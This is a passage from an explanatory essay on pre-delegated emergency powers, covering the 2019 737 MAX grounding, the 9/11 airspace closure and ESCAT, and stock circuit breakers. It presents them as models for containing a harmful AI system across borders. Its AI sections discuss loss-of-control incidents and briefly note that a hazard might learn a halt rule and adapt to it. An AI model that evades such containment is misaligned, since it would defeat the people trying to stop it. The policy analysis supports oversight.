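# Pre-delegated emergency authority in aviation, markets and global health, and what it offers for containing AI across borders

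## What is pre-delegated emergency authority?

Pre-delegated emergency authority is the power to take a specified measure in an emergency without further consent. A law, treaty or rulebook grants this power in advance to a named holder, which may be a person, an institution or an automatic rule. The best-known cases are the closure of North American airspace on 11 September 2001, the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges, and the international health emergencies that the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed similar arrangements for stopping an AI system that does harm across networks in several countries.

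Pre-delegated emergency authority is permission, given before an emergency, to act without asking when one occurs. The red stop button beside an escalator is a simple example, since anyone who sees a rider fall may press it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running systems, also describes the opposite arrangement. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger may only warn the employer and the workers, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court for an order. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, has authority much more like that of the person at the escalator. It can ground every aircraft of a type by an emergency order that takes effect at once, and courts review the order only afterwards. Congress gave the FAA this authority years before any particular crash, while the inspector has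 to seek approval with the danger still present.

### The seven parts

Any grant of pre-delegated emergency authority can be described in seven parts. The table lists them and applies them to Perez's account of the FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes.

| Part | What it settles | The 737 MAX grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition, measured or judged, that allows or requires the measure | The FAA's judgement of preliminary evidence, within days of the second crash |
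| Holder | Who or what acts | The FAA |
| Permitted measure | What the holder may do | Prohibit flight |
| Scope | What the measure covers, and where | The 737-8 and 737-9, for US operators and in US airspace |
| Exemptions | What may continue | Aircraft already in the air could fly on to their soonest planned landing |
| Time limit | When the measure lapses by itself | None |
| Reopening rule | When, by whom and in what order the halt ends | The FAA rescinded the order in November 2020; each aircraft needed specified corrections before it flew again |

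A time limit ends an emergency measure after a set period, whether or not anyone has dealt with the danger, while a reopening rule ends it once there is proof that the danger has been removed. The US Clean Air Act sets a time limit. When a lawsuit is not practicable, the environmental regulator can issue a directly effective emergency order that lasts for at most sixty days. The 737 MAX order instead followed a reopening rule. It set no date for the fleet's return, and the fleet returned on proof that the repair sequence had removed the risk.

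Perez divides the subject differently, into four questions: what people can physically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The table has no separate row for the last question. It falls under both the trigger and the holder because, when a trigger requires judgment, how well the holder applies it depends on their access to people who understand what is going wrong.

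A halt also needs two things that no grant of power can supply. The first is a control point, a place from which one order reaches most of the activity, such as an air traffic command centre or an exchange. The second is a safe resting state, in which the halted activity can wait without growing more dangerous. An aircraft on the ground is in such a state, but a loaded train on a slope may not be. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and applied too few hand brakes to hold it without help from the air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive that night, and firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed forty-seven people. Canadian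 and US regulators later issued emergency rules on how crews must secure a parked train.

### An automatic rule, an official's discretion, a declaration

The three fields differ most in the kind of authority they hand over. Stock exchanges use an automatic rule. The US market-wide circuit breaker halts trading on all the country's stock exchanges when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by a set percentage. The people who wrote the rule chose the threshold in advance, so nobody has to decide on the day. This makes the halt fast and predictable, but the rule misses any emergency that doesn't push the index down far enough.

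Air traffic control relies on an official's discretion. An official can order a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off, for a reason the rules did not anticipate, but the halt comes only as quickly as the official decides. The 737 MAX groundings show how much this can vary. Regulators were each free to act alone and were considering the same two crashes, but China's grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe's on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March, the last of the world's main aviation authorities to do so.

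At the WHO, the Director-General has delegated power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on health risks that cross borders. The declaration is a formal alert with advice, and governments still decide what to close, so the delegated power covers only raising the alarm. Railway passengers have long had a similar power. On current British carriages, Perez notes, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only sends a message to the driver, who decides whether to stop or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

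A declaration still has value. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, values the IHR because they require countries to pass on warnings within fixed times, so every government knows that the others have received the same warning. But such a system depends heavily on the standing of whoever issues the warning. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study from the London policy institute Chatham House, concludes that during the COVID-19 pandemic the WHO had no means of enforcement, had already lost strength, and could not become an effective coordinator.

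Working systems often combine discretion with fixed rules. On London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, any engine-driver, guard or gatekeeper who saw an obstruction could choose to clip a small explosive charge to the rail. A driver whose train set off the charge had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as another danger signal.

### Why delegate before the emergency?

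Emergency authority is delegated in advance mostly because consultation takes time, and the hazard can spread in the meantime. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Parts of England's National Health Service shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that pure improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and they want governments to write contingency powers now, with pre-defined conditions that activate them automatically.

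Leaving authority to be settled during a crisis causes delay and also leads to disputes over who has it. These disputes do much less harm when they happen before a crisis. In the same study's account of past crises, decisions came rapidly where others accepted the decision-maker as legitimate, and responses fragmented or stalled where they did not.

It also matters that somebody in particular holds the power. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. All of them had the authority to press the marked button, but none did. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Authority shared by everyone present gives no one a duty to act, and naming a holder and defining a trigger at least partly solves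 that problem.

Another reason to fix and publish a response in advance is that it removes some of the doubt about what others will do. Mengesha points to experiments in which players must pool money to avert a shared catastrophe. When they do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. The proposed explanation is that each player, unsure how the rest will respond, stops expecting joint action.

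But pre-delegating authority leaves decision-makers with fewer options. Mengesha also observes that firms resist written triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Governments presumably resist them for similar reasons. A more respectable objection is that consultation catches mistakes.

### When delegation pays

Comparing expected losses shows how these considerations trade off. When an alarm sounds, the holder can halt the activity at once, or consult others first and halt it only if they agree. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *g* the loss per hour while a real hazard continues, *T* the hours that consultation takes, *f* the share of false alarms that consultation would catch, and *C* the loss from a needless halt.

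If the alarm is real, acting at once saves *g* for each of *T* hours, so the expected saving is *p·g·T*. If the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − *p*, acting at once wastes *C*, but only in the share *f* of cases that consultation would have caught. The remaining false alarms end in a halt either way. Delegation therefore pays when

*p·g·T* > (1 − *p*)·*f·C*

The cost of halting for a real alarm appears on neither side, because that halt comes sooner or later under both arrangements.

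This example applies the condition to invented figures: *p* = 0.2, *g* = $2 billion an hour, *f* = 0.9 and *C* = $5 billion. If consultation takes twelve hours, the left side is 0.2 × 2 × 12 = $4.8 billion and the right side is 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = $3.6 billion, so delegation is the better policy. If consultation takes six hours, the left side falls to $2.4 billion, the right side is unchanged, and delegation is the worse policy. The two sides are equal at nine hours. Four in five alarms are false in this example, so delegation can be the better policy even when most alarms are false.

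The quality of the consultation matters as much as its length. If the people consulted catch only half of the false alarms, the right side drops to $2 billion and break-even comes at five hours. An anxious committee that approves nearly every halt adds delay but catches few false alarms.

Raising *C* has the opposite effect. If it is ten times higher, at $50 billion, break-even moves out to ninety hours. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion without the calculation. It finds that automatic breakers suit measures that people can quickly undo, and are generally a poor fit for shutting down power grids and other critical infrastructure, where a false alarm would do severe damage. The exception is an emergency that might disable the people who would have to decide, because *T*, in the terms used here, then has no upper limit.

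*C* is also easy to underestimate. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so the losses kept growing after the moratorium ended. False alarms also damage credibility, and Mengesha expects them to build pressure for looser standards.

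The condition assumes a constant loss per hour, which suits a hazard that does not spread. For a spreading hazard, the total loss over *T* hours should replace *g·T*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the loss is $0.1 billion in the first hour and doubles every hour after that, with everything else as before. If consultation takes seven hours, the left side is about $2.5 billion and delegation is still the worse option. At eight hours the left side is $5.1 billion and delegation becomes the better option, and at twelve hours it is about $82 billion. When a hazard spreads, a modest error in estimating how long consultation will take can therefore change which option is better.

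The comparison has two more serious omissions. First, it has no term for misuse of the power. Even a power as small as the train alarm is misused. One British operator recorded 219 deliberate activations in 2018. A government that can switch off a network has far stronger temptations than a train passenger, and the risk of misuse exists even in years without an alarm. Wilkinson and colleagues would therefore place their contingency powers under judicial limits, outside scrutiny and strict transparency. Second, the comparison treats *p*, *g* and *f* as fixed, but they are not fixed if the hazard can learn the rule and change its conduct in response.

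### Why writers on AI look to these fields

Containing an AI system means cutting a harmful system off from the networks, computers and accounts it uses. In Gruetzemacher's framework, a contained system may survive as long as it can no longer operate freely, and eliminating it is a separate, later task. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and Perez finds no American AI law that gives anyone the power to halt a system already running. Writers who want to fill these gaps have looked to fields where one party can already order a halt to fast, connected activity. Gruetzemacher models automatic breakers on market halts, Mengesha uses the IHR as a model for passing warnings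 between parties that do not answer to one another, and Perez borrows the idea of a staged return to service from the FAA's groundings. Consultation could still delay containment under the proposed schemes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require a developer to notify a government agency immediately, and at the latest within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate an emergency containment if it thought one appropriate. A developer that took the full 24 hours would add a day to *T* before the agency had begun to consult anyone.

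## Who closed North American airspace in 2001, and by what authority?

On 11 September 2001, less than an hour after the first crash into the World Trade Center, Ben Sliney ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land. He was national operations manager at the FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia. It was his first day in that job, and he did not wait for headquarters to agree. About fifteen minutes later, Canada's transport minister issued a separate order halting departures in Canada. The evidence mostly suggests that nobody that morning used the plan for clearing the skies that the US military had kept since the Cold War.

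### The closure by the clock

The FAA divided the country's airspace among 22 regional centres, which often made operational decisions independently of one another. The Command Center oversaw traffic flow across all of them, and FAA headquarters in Washington was responsible for the whole system.

Hijackers seized four airliners that morning. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, the first struck the North Tower at 8:46 and the second struck the South Tower at 9:03. Boston Center immediately told its regional office that it was stopping departures from every airport under its control. By about 9:05, New York Center had declared "ATC zero", which barred aircraft from taking off, landing or flying through its airspace. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, adds that a written order at 9:08 told aircraft already over the New York region to leave. It also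 covered flights leaving the Washington and Cleveland regions for New York.

By 9:25 the Command Center knew that two aircraft had hit the towers and that controllers had lost a third, American Airlines Flight 77. A manager there asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, and the Command Center ordered one while executives were still discussing it. *Shutting Down the Sky*, Dwyre's account for the US National Archives, describes it as the first national ground stop in the country's history. The order kept civil flights to every destination on the ground but did not affect aircraft already in the air.

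Flight 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37. The Command Center learned of the crash from news reports at 9:42, and Sliney then told all FAA facilities to instruct every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) reported two weeks later that, in practice, most airliners continued to the first suitable airfield, usually their original destination. Southwest Airlines had only three aircraft that needed to divert, while Continental ordered a hundred diversions.

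The formal closures came after the last hijacked airliner, United Airlines Flight 93, crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The FAA issued a notice closing all civil airports at 10:39, and at 11:06 its Advisory 036 suspended operations in the national airspace system. By 12:16 only military and essential emergency flights remained in the air. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator that day, testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) that an aircraft had landed roughly every two seconds. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident in 151 minutes, which is consistent with his figure.

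The Command Center was a good but imperfect control point. Its orders reached aircraft that were talking to controllers, but only 460 of the country's airports had control towers. Officials admitted that they would struggle to stop small aircraft from taking off at the more than 15,000 airports without one. On 12 September two F-16 fighters had to escort a Cessna to the ground in West Virginia because it had broken the ban.

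The closure was an impressive feat of traffic control, but it did little against the hijackings already under way. All four hijacked flights had taken off by 8:42, before the first crash, so a ground stop in response to that crash could not have held them. United 93 was still flying when the order to land went out, and its hijackers ignored it. It is much harder to establish whether the ground stop kept other hijackers from taking off. Sliney testified that he would have shut down a lot more, and sooner, if anyone had suggested to him at the first hijacking that a hijacker could fly the aircraft. By his account, he delayed because he did not know this, and he never claimed that he lacked the authority to act.

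### Times, numbers and the Transportation Secretary

The sources disagree about several of these details. According to the Commission, the Command Center ordered the national ground stop at 9:25. According to the FAA timeline that AIN obtained, FAA Administrator Jane Garvey gave a verbal order at 9:26, following one from Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta, and signed a written order at 9:29. The AIN report is dated 2007 but evidently comes from autumn 2001, when the FAA was still revising its timeline. Both accounts could be right if Garvey was confirming a stop that the Command Center had already begun.

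Estimates of the number of aircraft in the air vary. Early reports gave 4,300. Garvey told a House subcommittee on 21 September that 4,873 aircraft had been operating under instrument flight rules, which excludes small aircraft flying by sight. A later FAA statement put the total at 4,546. That total should be at least as high as Garvey's partial count, so either the two figures describe different moments or one is wrong. The Commission's "about 4,500" is the safest figure to use.

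Sources also disagree about when the skies were clear. Belger and Dwyre both give 12:16 p.m., but AIN reports an official FAA time of 2:16 p.m. The gap of exactly two hours looks like a copying error, but AIN also had field reports that the last airliner over the continental United States landed at 2:07 p.m., which supports the later time.

The dispute over Mineta's role matters more because it concerns who was in charge. His department at first stated that he had ordered all airborne traffic down at 9:25. That cannot be right as it stands, because the 9:25 order was a ground stop, which prevents takeoffs but does not bring down aircraft already in the air. By Mineta's own account, he gave his order after the Pentagon crash. In PBS's *Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta*, a broadcast interview, he recalled telephoning the FAA and telling it to bring every aircraft down, though he put their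 number at close to 2,200. Green (2002), in the online magazine Slate, retells the Washington Post's more colourful version, in which Mineta shouted the order to Belger, Belger replied that the FAA was bringing the aircraft down at the pilots' discretion, and Mineta swore at the idea of pilot discretion.

Such a call may well have taken place. Belger testified that people in the Department of Transportation were reaching the same conclusion as the managers in the field at the same time. But the Commission, which had the recordings and logs, attributes the order to Sliney. If Belger did tell Mineta that aircraft were already coming down, then even in the Post's account Mineta endorsed an order that was already being carried out.

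### Were the decisions Sliney's to make?

The Commission took sworn testimony from Sliney and Belger on 17 June 2004. Slade Gorton, a commissioner and former senator, told Sliney that on his first day he had made two decisions which "at one level at least" were not his to make. Sliney replied, "That is correct", but the question contained several claims and it is unclear which he was conceding. When Gorton asked why he had bypassed the usual command structure, Sliney answered that he believed he had the authority. His job was the safe and efficient operation of the national airspace system. Ground stops already covered Boston, New York and most of the East Coast, and reports of suspicious aircraft were still coming in. A national ground stop extended the same measure to the rest of the country.

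Gorton then asked Belger whether the formal protocol had required Sliney to get permission from headquarters. Belger said it had not. The Command Center made ground-stop decisions every day, he said, though obviously not on that scale, and it had the authority to make this one. Gorton asked both men whether anyone had criticised Sliney for the decision. Belger said he never had, and Sliney said he had heard only second-hand that someone was surprised.

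This testimony supports the ground stop much better than the order to land. Command Center staff used ground stops every day, and only the scope of this one was new. Ordering every aircraft to land was not part of their routine work, and Sliney did not claim that the order extended an existing practice. He said that his staff had been looking for something more to do, that supervisors and specialists had advised him, and that the Pentagon crash had prompted the decision. Belger's endorsement also came in reply to a question about ground stops. Neither man cited a written rule for either order.

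The authority for the landing order seems to have come from a general duty to keep the system safe, and from superiors who approved the order afterwards. This was looser than the statutory power used to ground the 737 MAX, and it might have looked weaker still if two aircraft had collided while landing. But the looseness also had advantages. By contrast, only headquarters could request fighter aircraft, and nobody there did so for United 93.

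A general mandate works only if its holder believes he has it. A few weeks before the hearing, Sliney was running the approach control facility for the New York area when an unidentified aircraft came towards the city at 16,000 feet and 300 knots, or five nautical miles a minute. He had it reported to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian air defence command, which asked whether he was requesting military intervention. Sliney, who had cleared the skies in 2001 without asking anyone, replied that he was only reporting facts and was not sure he had the power to request anything. He put the question to NORAD and FAA headquarters on a shared telephone line. After discussing the benefits of collaboration, they told him that he did have the power and could use it alone if time was short. The exchange took several minutes, and by the end of it the aircraft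 had passed Manhattan. It turned out to be on a photographic flight that nobody had coordinated with controllers.

### Did anyone carry out the Cold War plan?

The plan in force in 2001 was called Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids, or SCATANA. According to a U.S. Marine Corps document, the Defense Department, the Transportation Department and the Federal Communications Commission had drawn it up together, and NORAD was the agent responsible for it. In a defence emergency, the plan allowed the military to control civil as well as military traffic. It also provided for control of navigation aids, so that attacking aircraft and missiles could not steer by them.

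SCATANA dated from 1971, but the US and Canada had cleared their airspace before. In 1960, 1961 and 1962 their militaries ran exercises called Sky Shield, in which they grounded civil aircraft for hours while bombers simulated a Soviet attack. Airlines cancelled 2,900 passenger flights for the 1961 exercise, with more than two months' notice. SCATANA and its predecessors have had no publicly known field test since 1962, two years before Sliney started in air traffic control.

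Several accounts imply that the authorities used SCATANA in 2001. Six days after the attacks, The Register (2001), a technology news site, assumed that they must have invoked one of two emergency regimes, of which SCATANA was the more severe, but noted that some of the provisions had apparently gone unused. *NORAD, FAA, TSA update emergency preparedness plan* (Braymen, 2007), a NORAD news item, describes the shutdown alongside the plan then in effect, as if the plan had led to the shutdown. AIN's first report was more careful, stating that officials launched key SCATANA procedures "without officially invoking that plan by name".

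AIN later reported that the shutdown resembled the plan's procedures, but that FAA officials were probably unaware the plan existed and the agency had to retrieve it from its own archives afterwards. The Command Center's staff had relied on common sense and whatever information they had. The Commission similarly found that the defence of US airspace that day was improvised and did not follow existing training or protocols. That finding mostly concerns the search for the hijacked aircraft, but the Commission also counts the decision to land all aircraft among the cases in which FAA staff "thought outside the box".

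The most direct evidence is a NORAD directive from that day, quoted in Scott's Aviation Week article *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* (2002). It stated that SCATANA "is not implemented" and that only its priority codes were in use for approving flights. Scott places this decision after the landing order, when the military needed to work out who could fly. The civil satellite navigation signal also stayed on at full accuracy throughout. The authorities therefore used only the plan's priority list, and only after civilians had cleared the airspace without the plan.

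The list saved time for a small office of military reservists and FAA specialists, housed with the Command Center, which used it to decide which military flights could go first. Civil requests were harder to handle. For about three days, all flights except military, police, medical and firefighting ones needed approval through that office. The Treasury asked for 200 flights to distribute about $25 billion in cash to financial institutions in case more attacks followed. Accident investigators needed to reach the crash sites, and helicopters had to take workers off oil rigs in the Gulf of Mexico as hurricanes approached. Nobody had written exemptions for most of these flights in advance, so the staff worked them out by telephone.

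### Canada's own order

When the FAA ordered aircraft to land, it also closed US airspace to incoming international flights, which created a large problem for Canada. Roughly 500 flights were crossing the Atlantic and Pacific toward destinations that had just closed. According to a chronology by Transport Canada, the federal transport department, one or two were entering Canadian airspace every minute.

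The department instructed NAV CANADA, which runs the country's air traffic control, to send back every flight that had enough fuel to return to Europe, and 270 aircraft turned around. Another 224 passenger flights, carrying more than 33,000 people, and ten cargo flights landed at airports from Newfoundland to British Columbia. At 10:00 the transport minister, David Collenette, ordered a halt to all departures from Canadian airports except military, police and humanitarian flights. He issued another order to keep Canadian domestic flights out of US airspace.

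Collenette was giving a speech to airport executives in Montreal when the attacks began. He spent about two hours in a van to Ottawa, talking by mobile phone until most of the batteries in the vehicle had died, and arrived at 11:45. His foreword to Cader's *Four Days in September*, a booklet the department published, describes officials making unprecedented decisions before he got back, and closing the airspace with his approval. John Read, who was coordinating the response in place of a colleague away in Beijing, recalled that it took five minutes to sort the incoming flights into those that would turn back and those that would land. The minister therefore authorized the closure from the road, and officials decided how to carry it out. The chronology describes the halt as the minister's order but doesn't name a statute, so its exact legal basis is unclear.

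Canada had no suitable plan either. The department's Situation Centre, which opened at 9:21, had been built to coordinate the response to a large earthquake on the west coast. Staff hastily set up a system to track the diverted aircraft and passengers, and called it Operation Yellow Ribbon. They feared that hijackers might be aboard some of these flights too, so they kept passengers on the aircraft until officials had searched them and their baggage. Many people waited 16 hours or more. Gander, a town of about 10,000, received 38 aircraft and 6,656 people. At Stephenville, also in Newfoundland, security staff who normally screened about 37 passengers a day had to deal with more than 1,700.

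Canada made these choices itself. The US government had closed its own airspace, but it had no power to decide what happened to the flights that could no longer enter. An airliner past the point of no return needs a runway to stop safely, and the US halt went as smoothly as it did because Canada offered its own. If Canada had also closed its airspace to arrivals, the US order would have left some aircraft with nowhere to land.

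Mexico was outside these arrangements. NORAD joins only the United States and Canada, and the Sky Shield groundings had stopped at the Mexican border. Accounts of the closure generally use "North American airspace" to mean U.S. and Canadian airspace. AIN's survey of foreign responses in September 2001 covers governments and airlines from Tokyo to Brussels but has nothing on Mexico, so what Mexico did on 11 September remains unclear.

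### The plan that exists now

The *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006) entered the US Code of Federal Regulations in October 2006 and was still in force in July 2026. It reuses the name of an older plan that SCATANA had replaced. A NORAD officer whom Braymen quotes described the earlier response as "basically all or nothing", but ESCAT allows graded measures. A commander can limit routes or altitudes, close one area, admit only certain kinds of flight or clear the airspace completely.

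The power to invoke ESCAT belongs to the military. The commander of NORAD or one of its regional or sector commanders can invoke it for the 48 contiguous states, Alaska and Canada. The commander of US forces in the Pacific or an air defence commander designated for the area can invoke it for Hawaii and the Pacific territories. The orders then go to the regional centres through the FAA's Command Center, which was also the control point in 2001.

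A commander has full pre-delegated authority to implement the plan only if the military has declared an air defence emergency, which means that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is probable, imminent or under way. The Defense, Transportation and Homeland Security departments must agree to the measures if a neighbouring military command is attacked before any such declaration, or if there is a threat to national security too small to justify one.

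Even in an air defence emergency, the commander must consult the heads of the FAA and of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over aviation security after the attacks. He must also make every effort to get the Secretary of Defense's approval, "time and circumstance permitting". The text makes no such exception for consulting the civilian agencies, so read literally, it requires a commander under attack to consult them even when there is no time to get the Secretary's approval. After the declaration, he has the final word on how far the measures go.

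In 2001 the military would have been badly placed to decide whether to close the airspace. The air defenders had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked aircraft and none of the other three, while the FAA's Command Center was collecting reports from the whole country. The military's duty to consult the FAA may partly make up for this lack of information, as may a permanent conference call that now links all the regional centres with other government agencies. In his 2004 testimony, Belger was more worried about decision-making than about communications. Four agencies were by then involved, and he wanted them to practise together so that nobody would hesitate over who was in charge. ESCAT specifies who is in charge, but for most threats short of an air attack it still requires three departments to agree first.

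When a commander limits the volume of traffic, he can use a list of eight priorities.

| Priority | Main flights covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | The US President, the Canadian Prime Minister and their essential staffs; aircraft defending the continent; retaliatory strike aircraft; airborne command posts |
| 2 | Forces in or directly supporting military operations; federal flights directly supporting homeland security |
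| 3 | Forces deploying or preparing for the emergency; other search and rescue; reconnaissance of damage |
| 4 | Dispersal of tactical military aircraft and of airliners assigned to the military; certain training and test flights |
| 5 | Transport of commanders and key officials; aircraft that federal agencies operate or charter |
| 6 | State and local police; air ambulances; flights under approved emergency plans; deliveries essential to national security |
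| 7 | Other military flights |
| 8 | Everything else, including ordinary passenger flights |

The ranking reflects the list's wartime origins. An air ambulance ranks below a fighter on a test flight after maintenance, whereas in 2001 medical flights were among the few that needed no special approval. Flights in the first two groups go without delay or diversion. Flights in the eighth can still get permission case by case through the TSA and the military. Controllers handle emergencies and inbound flights past the point of no return individually. Whoever originates a flight must determine its priority and verify that the mission qualifies, so the system relies a good deal on honesty. During the phased reopening in 2001, some private operators gave false call signs to get around the restrictions.

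The plan also requires a test at least once a year, with at least 30 days' notice to the civil agencies. A military commander sends the Command Center a message that begins "Exercise, Exercise, Exercise" and asks it to simulate the restrictions. The message passes down to the regional centres and local facilities, which report back the times at which they complete their actions. No aircraft lands or diverts, and nobody broadcasts the message to pilots. The test therefore measures how fast an order travels between offices, not whether controllers could land thousands of aircraft at once, which was the hard part in 2001. The plan relies on written diversion plans for that task, and each regional centre has to review them every year. Sky Shield tested much more, but it grounded the continent's airlines for up to twelve hours.

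A real order must be authenticated, because a forged one could ground a whole country's aircraft. The commander and the Command Center must speak over a secure line, and the Command Center must call back over a secure line to confirm the order before the plan takes effect. Later messages can use ordinary lines. The call-back protects against an impostor but not against a real commander who is mistaken. On 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD loaded a simulation tape into a computer, and the system showed what looked like a genuine attack. The alert set SCATANA in motion, and controllers in one region prepared to ground all civil aircraft before NORAD found the error about six minutes later. If the Command Center had called back during those six minutes, NORAD would presumably have confirmed the order.

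## How do exchange circuit breakers stop trading?

For the US market-wide circuit breaker, a computer checks once a second whether the S&P 500 has fallen far enough below its previous close for a halt. Unlike ESCAT, the breaker doesn't require a commander's judgement or a call-back. The exchanges reached the present trigger percentages after several revisions over about 25 years.

### From the 1987 crash to a percentage rule

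On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The volume of orders overwhelmed the exchanges' systems and delayed reports of prices and trades. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two federal market regulators, reported that trading in many individual stocks had stopped by midday on 20 October. By then, major options and futures exchanges had also suspended business without coordinating with one another, and there were rumours that some clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, were in financial trouble.

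A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker who later became Treasury Secretary, reported on the 1987 crash in January 1988. It argued that exchanges should design coordinated halts in advance, since they would otherwise be "at the mercy of the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". If a market is going to seize up anyway, a planned halt does little more harm than the unplanned one it replaces.

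The exchanges adopted their first thresholds in October 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow halted trading for one hour, and a 400-point fall halted it for two. Those were about 12% and 19% of the index at the time, but the Dow kept rising, and by July 1996, 250 points was only 4.5%. The committee had envisaged quarterly reviews in its 1988 recommendations, yet the thresholds did not change for eight years. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, twice urged the exchanges to raise them. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points early in 1997. The SEC approved the new thresholds, though it still thought they were too low.

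The points thresholds stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997, when they triggered two halts. The Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., triggering a 30-minute halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points. This triggered a one-hour halt, but only half an hour of the session remained, so the market closed for the day. The President's Working Group concluded that the markets had been coping well and that neither halt was necessary. The Dow had fallen at least 4.54%, the drop that triggered the first halt, on 11 earlier days since 1945.

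In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with much higher ones, set as percentages of the Dow. The new rule failed to stop trading in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% threshold, and rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the plunge began at 2:32 p.m. and the 10% halt did not apply after 2:30. The exchanges then switched to the S&P 500, which covers far more of the market, and lowered the percentages.

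| Adopted | Measure | Thresholds | Standard halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Points on the Dow | 250 and 400 | One hour; two hours |
| 1996 | Points on the Dow | 250 and 400 | 30 minutes; one hour |
| 1997 | Points on the Dow | 350 and 550 | 30 minutes; one hour |
| 1998 | Percentage of the Dow, converted into points each quarter | 10%, 20% and 30% | One hour; two hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | Percentage of the S&P 500's previous close, recalculated daily | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

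The 7% threshold came from experience, not from a theory of markets. The exchanges' own review, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), describes it as in effect a compromise between a threshold that had proved too low in 1997 and one that had proved too high in 2010. Anyone setting a threshold for a kind of emergency that has never happened would have no such cases to work from.

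### The present rule on 9 March 2020

The rule has three levels. A fall from the previous day's close of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) halts trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% (Level 3) at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

The S&P 500 closed at about 2,972 on Friday 6 March 2020. Multiplying that by 0.93, 0.87 and 0.80 gives the thresholds for Monday 9 March.

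| Level | Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2,764 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 2,586 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 2,378 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The index fell through 2,764 at 9:34:13 a.m., and trading stopped until 9:49:13. Later that day the index was down as much as 8%, to about 2,734, but trading continued because a Level 1 halt can happen only once a day. Only a fall to 2,586 would have stopped trading again. Unless the index falls 20%, the breaker can halt the market for at most 30 minutes in a day.

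The 3:25 cut-off protects the close. A halt that begins just before then ends just before 3:40, which leaves 20 minutes of trading. Closing prices matter because firms use them to settle and hedge other contracts, and the President's Working Group thought the early close in 1997 could have caused severe losses if many options had expired that day. But the cut-off also means that a 19% fall at 3:30 p.m. would not stop trading.

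The rules make no similar allowance in the morning. On 16 March 2020 the index crossed the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had held their opening auctions. A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms considered preventing such early halts but decided against it.

Level 1 and Level 2 halts end after a fixed time. Trading can resume without anyone showing that the selling has subsided, whereas Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX was fixed before it could fly again. Each stock does, however, reopen through an auction that sets a new price.

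### One signal for every exchange

Each stock exchange put the same provisions into its own rulebook, as did the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. No single authority imposed them. The SEC approved them together in May 2012 as a pilot, which it extended several times. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the New York Stock Exchange applied in July 2021 to make its version permanent and expected the others to file near-identical proposals. Because the rule is in its own rulebook, an exchange that might prefer to stay open during a crash has already agreed to stop trading. But amending the rule takes the same agreement, which is partly why the outdated thresholds lasted until 1997.

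The signal itself travels in a few steps, which the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group set out:

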